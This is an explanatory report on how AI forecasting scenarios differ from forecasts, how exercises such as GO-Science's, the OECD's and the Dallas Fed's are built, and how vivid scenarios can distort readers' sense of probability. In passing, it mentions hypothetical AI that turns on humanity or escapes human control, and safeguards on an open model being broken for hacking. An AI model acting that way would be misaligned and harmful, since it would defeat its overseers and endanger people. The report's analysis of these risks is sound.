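# Scenarios in AI forecasting and how audiences respond to them

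## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach given levels of capability and what will follow. They produce two kinds of document. Some give numerical estimates, such as a date, a range of dates, or a probability. Others tell a story in which one development leads to the next, often with years or even months attached. Both may mention a year such as 2027, so readers can easily mistake one for the other.

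A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, which its author doesn't claim is the most likely one. A *forecast* states what its author expects, or how probable the possible outcomes are. People in the field call a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability an *AI timeline*. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a standard textbook treatment, similarly contrasts scenarios, each of which may have a low probability, with other methods of forecasting by judgement, which aim at a likely outcome.

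Published definitions of "scenario" agree far more than writers on the subject often claim, according to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018). Spaniol and Rowland collected 405 passages containing "a scenario is" or "scenarios are" from the planning literature since 1967, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words. "Future" appeared 85 times, "possible" 26, "plausible" 19 and "story" 18. Neither "likely" nor "probable" was among the 26 most common terms, partly because most of the sample came from a school of planners that rejects probabilities. Their composite definition also requires scenarios to come in sets of contrasting alternatives, which is too strict for AI, where some of the best-known scenarios, including AI 2027, follow one main story.

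Other researchers use the word even more loosely. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) repeat an older division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen?), explorative (what can happen?) and normative (how can we reach a given target?). A predictive scenario in this scheme is a forecast told as a story. Scenarios are nonetheless becoming more common in AI research. Of the 59 computing papers in their review, which covers 2015 to January 2025, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

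### Base cases, consensus forecasts and displacement

Planners who publish a set of scenarios usually label one as their central expectation. That one is the *base case* (central banks call it the baseline), and the others are *alternative scenarios*. Businesses usually use three scenarios, which EBSCO's *Scenario analysis* lists as a base case, a best case and a worst case.

*Business as usual* is a scenario in which current policy continues. People often confuse it with the base case, but the two coincide only if the authors expect current policy to continue. A forecaster who thinks that governments will soon license large AI training runs should include licensing in the base case and keep business as usual as an alternative. Authors choose a worst case for its severity, to show how bad things could get, but they can only choose from the outcomes they have thought of.

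A *conditional forecast* assumes that a given scenario occurs. *Uncertainty Analysis of Global Climate Change Projections* (Webster, Forest and colleagues, 2001) gave a median warming of 2.3 °C between 1990 and 2100 in the absence of mitigation policies, with a 95% interval from 0.9 °C to 5.3 °C. Those figures don't show how likely governments were to act. An *unconditional forecast* covers all the scenarios, weighting each by its probability. If a journalist leaves out the phrase about mitigation policies, the conditional forecast reads as an unconditional one, which the scientists never made.

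A *consensus forecast* summarises the forecasts of many people, usually by their median, and it can be badly wrong. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. Wack (1985), an oil-company planner, gives this example in *Scenarios*, his case against relying on forecasts at all.

*Displacement* occurs when readers or media use a less likely scenario in place of the base case or the consensus forecast. The scenario they use is usually a *salient scenario*, one that draws attention or is easy to remember whatever its probability. Suppose a company's planners present a base case of steady sales and a vivid worst case to which they give 5%. The directors displace the base case if they budget as though the worst case were the expected one, but not if they buy insurance against it and go on budgeting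 for steady sales. A reader who had never considered a risk, and who raises its probability from 1% to 5% after reading about it, may also have learned something rather than displaced a forecast.

### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American defence research organisation RAND Corporation, began using scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), he laid out alternative paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. The word "scenario" came from the film business. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten proposed it because the newer term, "screenplay", did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked that it emphasised making a story or a myth rather than forecasting.

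Kahn gave his own account in *The Use of Scenarios*, published by the Hudson Institute, which he founded in the 1960s. When critics called scenarios misleading because they were divorced from reality, he replied that nobody was using them to predict. He also advised analysts not to confine themselves to probable or conventional situations, since history regularly produces events that most observers would have called implausible. He mentioned only in passing that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and may do little or nothing for the others, which is how displacement begins.

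Pierre Wack brought the method into business. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), he had headed planning at Shell's French company and developed the practice at the parent group with his colleague Ted Newland. Since 1965, Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Internal studies with longer horizons suggested that they could not, because the oil market was about to turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market. Wack did not think better forecasters would help. He argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right while the world stays as it was, but fail at the big shifts, when a company most needs them.

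His first attempts at an alternative also failed. In France his team combined two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would liberalise the oil market. Managers could conclude nothing from the four scenarios that resulted. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management six scenarios in two families. The A family had an oil supply disruption around 1975. In the B family supply somehow remained sufficient, and the planners built it largely so that their audience would disbelieve it. One of the B scenarios, called "three-miracles", required enormous discoveries in every oil province at once, producer countries willing to deplete their reserves to suit consumers, and years without any war, accident or peak in demand that would call for spare capacity. The audience appreciated the presentation, but in the following months no more than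 a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

This shocked Wack, and he changed his aim. He reasoned that each manager decides within a mental model of the world, and that even a well-made document changes nothing if it leaves that model intact. So the 1973 scenarios were meant to change the model. The disruption moved into what Shell called the surprise-free scenario, in effect the base case. Business as usual, with its continued growth, now appeared only in two "phantom" scenarios. These delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years and let the planners measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

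The oil embargo followed in October 1973. Wack credits the scenarios with preparing Shell for it, and this claim established the method's reputation. But the account is his own, and he concedes that the events of October convinced any managers who still doubted, so readers can't use it to separate the effects of the scenarios from those of the embargo.

### The dispute over probabilities

Neither Kahn nor Wack attached probabilities to scenarios. Ian Wilson, who ran a similar project at General Electric, did at first but stopped when he later worked alongside the Shell planners. Millett sets out the reasons this school has since given for avoiding probabilities. A probability gives a false impression of precision and makes a plausible story look like a prediction. Managers who see a "most likely" label will plan for that scenario and neglect the others, although an unlikely one may pose the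 greatest threat. Teams can also usually agree on which scenarios are plausible, but rarely on how probable they are.

The other school bases its case on how readers behave. Millett agrees that all scenarios should get equal treatment, but in his experience executives drift towards the one they find most interesting, usually the one that suits the company's culture or its hopes. He argues that stating probabilities makes them look at likely futures they dislike and makes the planners explain their reasoning. At the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, he worked with software for estimating these probabilities formally. Experts chose up to 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible outcomes by a target year, assigned every outcome a starting probability, and judged how far each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. The program adjusted the probabilities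 accordingly and grouped the outcomes that tended to occur together into scenarios, ranked by how often they came up. Millett draws on more than 100 such projects, so he knows the practice well, but he is also defending his own product. He offers no measurements of how readers behaved with and without probabilities.

Climate scientists have also disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In *Uncertainty and climate change assessments*, Reilly, Stone and colleagues (2001) wanted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to quantify uncertainty consistently for the few results that matter most to policy. Advocates of probabilities added that if experts don't provide them, decision-makers will make up their own to suit their politics. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert,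 Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) reply that politicians will also believe whichever expert probabilities fit their existing values. Their deeper objection is to relying on probabilities when experts cannot agree on the model of the system or its inputs. In those cases, they would start with a policy, search a large number of scenarios for those in which it fails, and only then ask how probable those failures would have to be to justify choosing a different policy.

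The Shell school emphasizes the word "plausible", which is supposed to free people from thinking about odds. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such wording in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Participants in a simulated planning exercise, about either the coronavirus or the UK housing market, had to name extreme high and low outcomes. Some were told that the values should be extreme yet "probable", others "plausible" and others "surprising". The first two groups gave values that did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" group gave more extreme ones. A follow-up analysis indicated that people understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. The participants were inventing values rather than reading a finished scenario, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the words are equivalent. But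 the results suggest that calling a scenario plausible may not stop readers from thinking it is likely.

Some of the disagreement over probabilities is smaller than it looks. Wack wrote that the A family of scenarios emerged as the most likely, and the case against the three miracles rested partly on an estimate by Shell's exploration staff, who gave a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in each oil province and a very small chance of finding them in all. Shell therefore left the numbers out of its scenarios but still ranked them by likelihood. Treating all scenarios as equally likely also implies probabilities, since four equally likely scenarios can have at most 25% each. The harder problem is that a handful of scenarios never covers every possible future, so their probabilities should add up to less than 100%, leaving a share for everything the planners did not think of. Half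 a century after Shell's first trials, Batchelor (2021) still listed obstacles of this general kind in *Scenarios with Probabilities for Financial Forecasting*.

The remaining empirical question is whether readers who get no probabilities keep several futures in mind or settle on one.

### The most likely year and the median year

Dates bring a difficulty of their own, which an invented AI timeline makes plain. A forecaster gives these chances that AI will first reach some stated capability in a given year:

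| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| Later years | 45%, spread thinly | 100% |

The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2027. The *median*, the year AI is equally likely to arrive before or after, is 2030, because the running total passes 50% during that year. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail: AI cannot arrive before the present, but it can arrive very late. The forecaster can therefore truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 76% chance AI arrives later.

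Suppose the forecaster writes a story set in 2027. The choice is reasonable because no other year is likelier, but the story has only a 16% chance of getting the year right. Each further detail about companies, governments or machines can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. Even if nobody has said anything false, a reader who takes 2027 as the expected date will have a date three years earlier than the forecast.

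Conditional forecasts can mislead readers in a similar way. Suppose the same forecaster gives a 30% chance of a slump in AI investment, and a chance of arrival by the end of 2030 of 20% with a slump and 70% without one. The unconditional forecast is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55, the 55% in the table. Someone who quotes the 70% without its condition overstates the forecast by 15 percentage points. A *signpost* is an observable event, named in advance, that would show which scenario is coming about. Here it might be a year of falling spending on data centres, after which the forecaster would move the unconditional forecast towards 20%.

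### What different kinds of evidence can show

Psychological theory can explain why and under what conditions a vivid story might raise a reader's estimate of its probability, but it seldom predicts by how much. Measuring that requires experiments. If researchers randomly choose which forecasters see a scenario, they can attribute the difference in answers to the scenario. If the questions later resolve, they can also check whether the scenario made the forecasts better or worse. But the task in these experiments is artificial and usually short, with little at stake for participants.

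Survey experiments apply the same random assignment to the general public. They can measure how a description of the future affects worry or support for a policy, but an answer given minutes after reading is weak evidence of what the person will believe a month later or how they will act. Expert panels show how informed people divide their probabilities among several scenarios and how much they disagree. This gives researchers a consensus forecast to compare against when they look for displacement. Researchers cannot measure how the scenarios affect the panel members themselves unless some members answer without seeing any, and the panel's consensus may be as wrong as that of the five forecasters of 1981.

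Observed cases, whether a central bank's long use of scenarios or a single document that reaches millions, have real audiences with money and policies at stake. But they have no comparison group, and other news arrives in the same week, as it did at Shell in October 1973, so an observer has to judge how much of the reaction the scenario caused.

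## How scenario exercises about AI are built

Scenario writers decide what their scenarios will be about, how far ahead to look, which uncertainties will separate one future from another, how many futures to keep, and whether to tell readers which one to expect. Each choice can steer readers towards a particular future, even when the writers give no probabilities.

The British government built a set of AI scenarios and later rewrote them, so its choices are unusually easy to follow. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which brings scientific advice into government, developed five scenarios for 2030 in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The resulting report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. In June 2026, GO-Science published five rewritten scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

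### The question, the horizon and the uncertainties

GO-Science uses scenarios to explore what AI could mean for Britain by 2030, including for jobs, cyberattacks and relations between states. It assumes that the UK government introduces no new policies, so that officials can add one and see what difference it makes. All the scenarios therefore depend on an assumption that GO-Science called implausible in its first report.

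The assumption also made the first set gloomier. Most experts GO-Science spoke to thought governments would have to act to secure AI's benefits and limit its risks. Since the scenarios could contain no such action, GO-Science left out any future that was largely benign. It explained that better futures were plausible, but a reader who skipped the explanation could easily conclude that the government expected AI to go badly.

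Some scenario exercises cover much less than others. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on how capable AI systems could be in 2030. It treats investment, regulation and public opinion mainly as factors that could speed up or slow progress. By contrast, the five stories in *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, run to about 2029 and cover economic growth, geopolitics, security and how much control people keep over their lives.

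Planners then look for *critical uncertainties*, which are factors that are both important and hard to predict. An important factor that is easy to predict belongs in every scenario, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. GO-Science first chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In 2026 it stopped counting job losses from AI as part of use and made them a sixth uncertainty, because a country may use AI widely without losing many jobs.

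The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. It excluded a global recession, for example, because a recession would affect AI mainly by reducing investment, and job losses because they follow from what AI can do. Independence matters because a factor that always changes with another adds no new scenarios. If more capable AI were always more widely used, there would be no point in a scenario with very capable systems that hardly anyone uses.

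The think tank turned each of its nine factors into a yes-or-no question. The answer for "Automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster. The answer for "Powerful open-weight models" is yes if anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. These thresholds are easier to check than GO-Science's five-point scales, whose ends are described in words, but they lose differences of degree, so a speed-up of 2.9 times gets the same answer as no speed-up.

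### Combining the uncertainties

The simplest method is a two-by-two grid. Planners pick two uncertainties, give each two outcomes, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the advance of AI and the development of workers' skills as its two uncertainties. In its scenario "Supercharged Progress", AI makes exponential breakthroughs and most people are ready to work with it. A grid is easy to remember, but it covers only two uncertainties, and Wack's team in France had already found that four neatly divided scenarios could leave managers unable to draw any conclusions.

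*Morphological analysis* can handle more uncertainties. Planners list the possible outcomes of every uncertainty, form all the combinations, and discard the inconsistent ones. GO-Science gave each of its original five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each.

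The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers, too many to judge one at a time, so the team looked at pairs and triplets of answers. Each pair appears in a quarter of the combinations, so rejecting one pair removes 128 of them. For example, the team rejected every future in which the United States and China are in an all-out AI race but AI has not yet begun to automate its own development, because it thought only such automation would make AI urgent enough for governments to race. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future.

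The think tank also dropped some combinations for reasons other than incoherence. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said these futures were not unlikely, but that misuse mattered more to policymakers.

Readers can't work out probabilities by counting scenarios. Three of the five scenarios in GO-Science's first set scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for AI capability, but this doesn't mean that GO-Science or its experts gave highly capable AI a 60% chance. The experts had voted for variety, which favours unusual futures over several versions of the most likely one.

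Another approach is to vary one thing and describe several levels of it. Hobbs and colleagues do this with the pace of AI progress:

- *Progress Stalls*: AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025, though companies have found more uses for it.
- *Progress Slows*: AI is a useful assistant that can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- *Progress Continues*: AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
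- *Progress Accelerates*: AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own.

Economists at the AI company Anthropic also run three levels of change (modest, substantial and extreme) through the same economic model (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026). With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to the unemployment rate. With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute also presents its expert panels with three levels of progress.

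Levels are easy to compare, but they suggest that everything about AI speeds up or slows down together. Hobbs and colleagues score AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The four main scenarios assume that the abilities keep their current relative rates of progress. To allow for other outcomes, the paper adds two variants to each scenario. In the two variants of Progress Continues, for example, "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", some abilities fall behind the others.

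Scenario writers can also give one story more than one ending. The Centre for Future Generations does this in each of its five scenarios, which have two endings each. In "Plateau", AI progress slows, and in 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better and AI stocks crash, but people still find AI useful. In the other, the gamble works, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, researchers break its safeguards, and hackers then use it.

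Some scenarios branch into more than one ending. The branch shows readers which event the outcome depends on, but it can also make everything before it look settled, because readers see no alternative to the earlier events. AI 2027, whose reception is covered later in this report, has two endings that share the same history up to 2027.

### How the British scenarios changed between 2023 and 2026

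In an annex to its 2026 report, GO-Science matches each new scenario to the most similar old one and lists the main changes in their scores, which run from 1 to 5.

| First set (2023) | Revised set (2026) | Changes that GO-Science lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access raised from 1 to 2, adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1 |
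| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | New scenario; parts of the old one moved to Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety lowered from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |

The scores in the 2023 and 2026 sets aren't directly comparable, so Open Frontier's lower capability score doesn't necessarily reflect a more pessimistic view of AI. GO-Science scores each scenario relative to the present and to what could plausibly happen by 2030. In the 2026 set, even a capability score of 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". A 1 in 2026 may therefore describe more capable AI than a 3 did in 2023.

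In AI Disappoints, capabilities have improved only somewhat since the early 2020s, and investors are looking for something new to invest in. In its successor, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields such as cybersecurity, but still struggles with open-ended work. GO-Science now thinks it unlikely that AI will "conclusively disappoint". In less than three years, it substantially raised the low end of its range of scenarios while keeping the same target year.

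After the revision, none of the five new scenarios combines high capability with low adoption, the future that a sceptic about AI's economic effects might most want to see. The earlier set had one such scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. GO-Science acknowledges that cost, law or public distrust could hold back adoption of very capable AI, but says that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used.

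The new set is more balanced in other respects. GO-Science added Augmented Growth, in which most workers keep their jobs and the economy booms, to show opportunities as well as risks. It also chose more neutral names. "AI Disappoints" and "AI Disrupts the Workforce" gave readers a negative impression before they read the scenarios, whereas "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" leave more room for both good and bad outcomes. The change in tone may affect how officials use the set, but GO-Science offers no evidence on this, and survey experiments would be needed to test how the names affect the public.

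The scores are judgements, and not very precise ones. GO-Science's annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the full description of the scenario gives it a 3. The difference is minor, but it is a reason for caution about using the scores in a model.

### Saying which future to expect

GO-Science names no base case and says that estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of its report. Like the Shell planners, it holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve the deepest uncertainties. Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities either, and conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of their four scenarios. But they do more than most to help readers judge for themselves, by giving reasons for and against each one. They compare their Progress Stalls scenario to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about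 500 knots.

Authors who avoid numerical probabilities often still make forecasts in words, which nobody can score. GO-Science says that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and nations compete at that level, so GO-Science evidently considers this part of the scenario less likely than not. The Centre for Future Generations calls non-disruptive futures unlikely and says that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even the AI that already exists could change work and culture as it spreads.

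Labels can also suggest a base case when the authors intend none. Both the British and the OECD sets describe one pace of progress as a continuation of current trends, with slower and faster alternatives. Readers who expect trends to continue will probably treat that pace as the central one. GO-Science adds to the confusion by calling its whole set a "shared baseline" for government thinking, meaning a common starting point for planning rather than the future it expects.

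When scenarios are published without probabilities, users judge for themselves how likely each one is. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the GO-Science scenarios to test its plans, but assumed that AI would be highly capable. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. This choice may be sound, since AI in the slow scenarios is still much more capable than in 2026, and the department wanted to stress-test its plans. But in both of the omitted scenarios, AI companies' valuations fall in 2028 and the fall spreads to the wider market, so they would have tested a different weakness in a health service that had come to depend on those companies.

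### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central banking system, published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. They plotted US output per person from 1870 to 2024 and extended it to 2050 along four paths. They said which future they found most reasonable, but also included human extinction on the chart.

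In one of Wynne and Derr's four scenarios, AI merely keeps living standards growing at their historical rate of about 1.9% a year. In another, it raises annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade, which adds only a few thousand dollars to output per person by 2050. They call this scenario "more reasonable", so it is in effect their base case, although they don't use that term. The other two scenarios follow a *singularity*, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In one, machines end scarcity and output rises sharply. In the other, they turn on humanity and output falls to zero. Wynne and Derr write that there is little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme.

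Their choice of paths leaves a large gap between the base case and the extremes. The base case's 0.3 points come from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, who estimated that AI could add between 0.3 and 3.0 points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 1.5. If the whole gain shows up in output per person, an extra 0.3 points a year would leave it about 3% above trend after ten years, compared with about 16% for 1.5 points and 34% for 3 points. The chart shows neither of these larger gains, though both are far less extreme than the singularity, so the only alternatives it gives a reader who finds 0.3 points too low are the extremes.

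The chart spread well beyond the usual readers of regional central bank research. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reported that it was circulating among policymakers and investors, and listed "human extinction" first among the futures in its headline. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, opened his column with the joke that a central bank had modelled the end of humanity and found that GDP goes to zero. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that the two extreme lines were not based on any model and that the bank was drawing "fan fiction".

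Extinction was clearly the scenario that stood out, but Thornhill went on to report the modest boost as the economists' "central forecast", and Moneywise called it the realistic path. Neither used extinction in place of the base case, so displacement did not occur in their articles. Three articles are a small sample, though, and they don't show what readers remembered. The chart did make displacement easier, because all the paths look equally official on it. The warning that the extremes deserve little weight appears only in the text, so anyone who shared the image alone omitted it.

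### Who takes part

Two people wrote the Dallas Fed's article, but the other sets drew on many more. GO-Science consulted over 70 experts for its first set and an accompanying paper on risks, and 13 government bodies joined the workshops for the revision. Outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economists Anton Korinek and Diane Coyle. Nine national delegations and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped Hobbs and colleagues.

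Wide consultation helps authors find mistakes, but it also means that the same people influence several sets of scenarios. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is one of the outside experts GO-Science thanks. The Centre for Future Generations exchanged feedback with the group behind AI 2027 and took GO-Science's use of morphological analysis as support for its own. According to the OECD, its scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The GO-Science and OECD sets agree that AI might do month-long tasks by 2030, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between sets written independently would be.

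| Design choice | GO-Science | Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Centre for Future Generations | Wynne and Derr (Dallas Fed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What AI could mean for the UK without new UK policy | How capable AI could become | How AI could affect economies, power and society | How AI could change US living standards |
| Horizon | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 2030 | About 2029 | 2050 |
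| Uncertainties | Five in 2023, six in 2026 | Pace of progress, scored on nine abilities | Nine yes-or-no questions | Growth in output per person |
| How combined | Morphological analysis and an expert vote | Levels of one variable, plus variants | Morphological analysis, then branching stories | Separate lines on one chart |
| Number | Five | Four, with eight variants | Five, with two endings each | Four |
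| Base case | None | None | None | One path called "more reasonable" |
| Likelihoods | Declared out of scope | No probabilities, but reasons for and against each | Non-disruptive futures called unlikely | Little weight on the two extremes |
| Names and tone | Mostly problems in 2023, more neutral in 2026 | Neutral | Dramatic, such as "Decentralised mayhem" | Plain text, dramatic chart |
| Signposts | Left to users | Ability scores and task lengths | Thresholds for each question | None |
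| Participants | Officials and outside experts | OECD staff, outside experts, national delegations | Staff, senior fellows, an expert group | Two authors |

### Tying scenarios to forecasts

A scenario for 2030 is of little use to forecasters until someone says what it implies about earlier years. GO-Science leaves this to the officials who use its scenarios, and advises them to ask what they would need to measure to tell which future is approaching. Hobbs and colleagues attach numbers. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI systems in mid-2030 can complete software tasks that take a human expert 4 hours, with a 50% success rate. For tasks that require navigating real websites, the equivalent task length is 4 minutes.

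The paper came out in February 2026 and used evidence up to October 2025. GO-Science cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that by February 2026 the best models could already do software tasks of about 12 hours half of the time. That is three times the level that the scenario allows for 2030. Progress could still stall in other fields, because software is unusually easy for AI to practise on, as a computer can check the answers. But Progress Stalls now deserves less weight in the OECD set than the evidence up to October 2025 supported. Readers can see this because the scenario included a number they could compare with later results.

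Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance how likely the signposts are. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by a researcher at Convergence Analysis, recommends using scenarios alongside forecasting, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods reliably predict the course of AI. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock have proposed combining the two by having planners attach to each scenario a cluster of questions that will have clear answers fairly soon, and having forecasters estimate the probability of each answer. The answers to a well-chosen cluster can indicate whether a scenario has become more or less likely, though no single question can settle whether it will happen.

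The choice of questions matters because some events would happen in almost any future. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a fast scenario for AI and 70% to a gradual one. The Centre for Future Generations considered two factors that could serve as questions if given a date: whether AI will at least triple the speed of AI research, and whether more than a billion people will use AI every week. The probabilities below are invented.

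| Event by the chosen date | Chance in the fast scenario | Chance in the gradual scenario | Chance of the fast scenario if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI triples the speed of AI research | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| A billion people use AI weekly | 95% | 90% | 31% |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule. For the first event, it is (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 72%. If AI triples the speed of research, the forecaster should therefore raise the probability of the fast scenario from 30% to 72%. The billionth user would make headlines but should hardly change the forecaster's estimate, because the forecaster expected that event in both scenarios.

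The denominator in the same calculation, 0.25, is the unconditional forecast for the research question, or 25%. If other forecasters put the chance at 15%, either they think the fast scenario is less likely than 30% or the two groups disagree about what the scenarios imply, and the comparison lets them find out which. Forecasters should avoid counting the same evidence twice. A tripling of research speed and a jump in AI-written code would usually arrive together, so seeing both is not much more informative than seeing one.

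A joint exercise by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute shows how much work it takes to build a scenario exercise. The organisers started from about 20 important indicators, considered which government policies and actions by leading AI companies could affect them, and wrote questions to match. They then formed teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster. Only about 20 people took part, and an average of five or six answered each question, so the organisers warned readers not to treat the median forecasts as authoritative. Small groups are probably hard to avoid when each question requires specialist knowledge.

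Questions of this kind also tend to be about things that are easy to check. Forecasters can agree far more easily on whether someone has published a model above a certain size than on whether anyone has found a method that reliably gives AI systems their developers' goals. The Centre for Future Generations still includes the harder question among its nine, and it may matter more than the other eight.

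### Testing a policy against a written future

Planners can also use scenarios to test a plan without estimating how likely each scenario is. GO-Science recommends *stress testing*, in which officials check one policy against all five scenarios to find where it fails, and *backcasting*, in which they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, suggests a more demanding test for anyone who proposes an AI policy. They should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and worry if they can't. The group adds that a successful story doesn't prove that the policy is good.

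The test mainly exposes vagueness. For example, someone who wants America to beat China to human-level AI must say what America does after it wins, and someone who wants to retrain displaced workers must say which jobs they will move to if AI can soon do those too. The group also caught its own mistake while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities to match.

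Whether a policy passes scenario scrutiny depends heavily on the scenario. The AI Futures Project argues that making AI companies liable for harm would do little in the world of AI 2027, where two companies race towards systems that may escape human control within months. But it accepts that liability could work well if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, since courts could still make companies pay. Supporters and opponents of liability therefore disagree largely about which future is more likely. Scenario scrutiny cannot settle that question, but it can help them see that this is what they disagree about.

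The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its test has drawbacks. A story has to follow one course of events and can't keep stopping to give the probability of each event. Writers may grow more confident just because they have filled in the details. They may also fix on one future and design policies that work only there, which the project thinks is perhaps the greatest risk. It recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points, so the test needs the variety that a set like GO-Science's has from the start. The project's examples are all illustrations, which it describes as oversimplified, and it has no evidence yet that policies tested this way do better than others.

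Its check for unrealistic behaviour has proved more controversial. At each step, writers should ask whether every government and company in the story is acting in its own interests, since a treaty that everyone has a reason to break will probably fail. One reader objected in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog that governments often act on a leader's pride or whim. The reply was that a plan may rely on a leader acting irrationally, but only if its author gives a reason to expect it. Another commenter pointed out that stories tend to take for granted who has the authority to stop an AI project, though people may fight over that authority.

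Role-play exercises such as Intelligence Rising deal with some of these problems by having a different person play each government or AI company, so that the story develops from their decisions. The AI Futures Project, judging its own tabletop exercise, reports that the scenarios are fairly realistic in this respect, because each player pursues their own role's aims and no single author can make everyone cooperate. But players risk nothing by starting a race or breaking a treaty, and the organisers choose the roles and the opening situation, so frequent disasters in a game are poor evidence that the real world will end in disaster.

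## Why a vivid scenario can change judgements of probability

The AI Futures Project warned that writers may grow more confident in a story just because they have filled in the details. Psychologists have studied similar effects since the 1970s, mostly in people who read or imagine an event that someone else has described. They found that a description can change how likely people think the event is, even if it gives no new evidence. Their classic experiments used short questions about illness, sport, crime and politics rather than long stories about AI, so they are a better guide to the direction of any effect from AI scenarios than to its size.

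### More detail, less probability

Suppose a scenario has five steps: AI learns to write software without help, its developer uses it to speed up research, a foreign government steals the AI, the developer's own government takes over the project, and the two countries sign a treaty. A reader thinks each step is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Every step seems likely to the reader, but the story is about twice as likely to fail as to come true. With ten such steps, the chance drops to about 11%.

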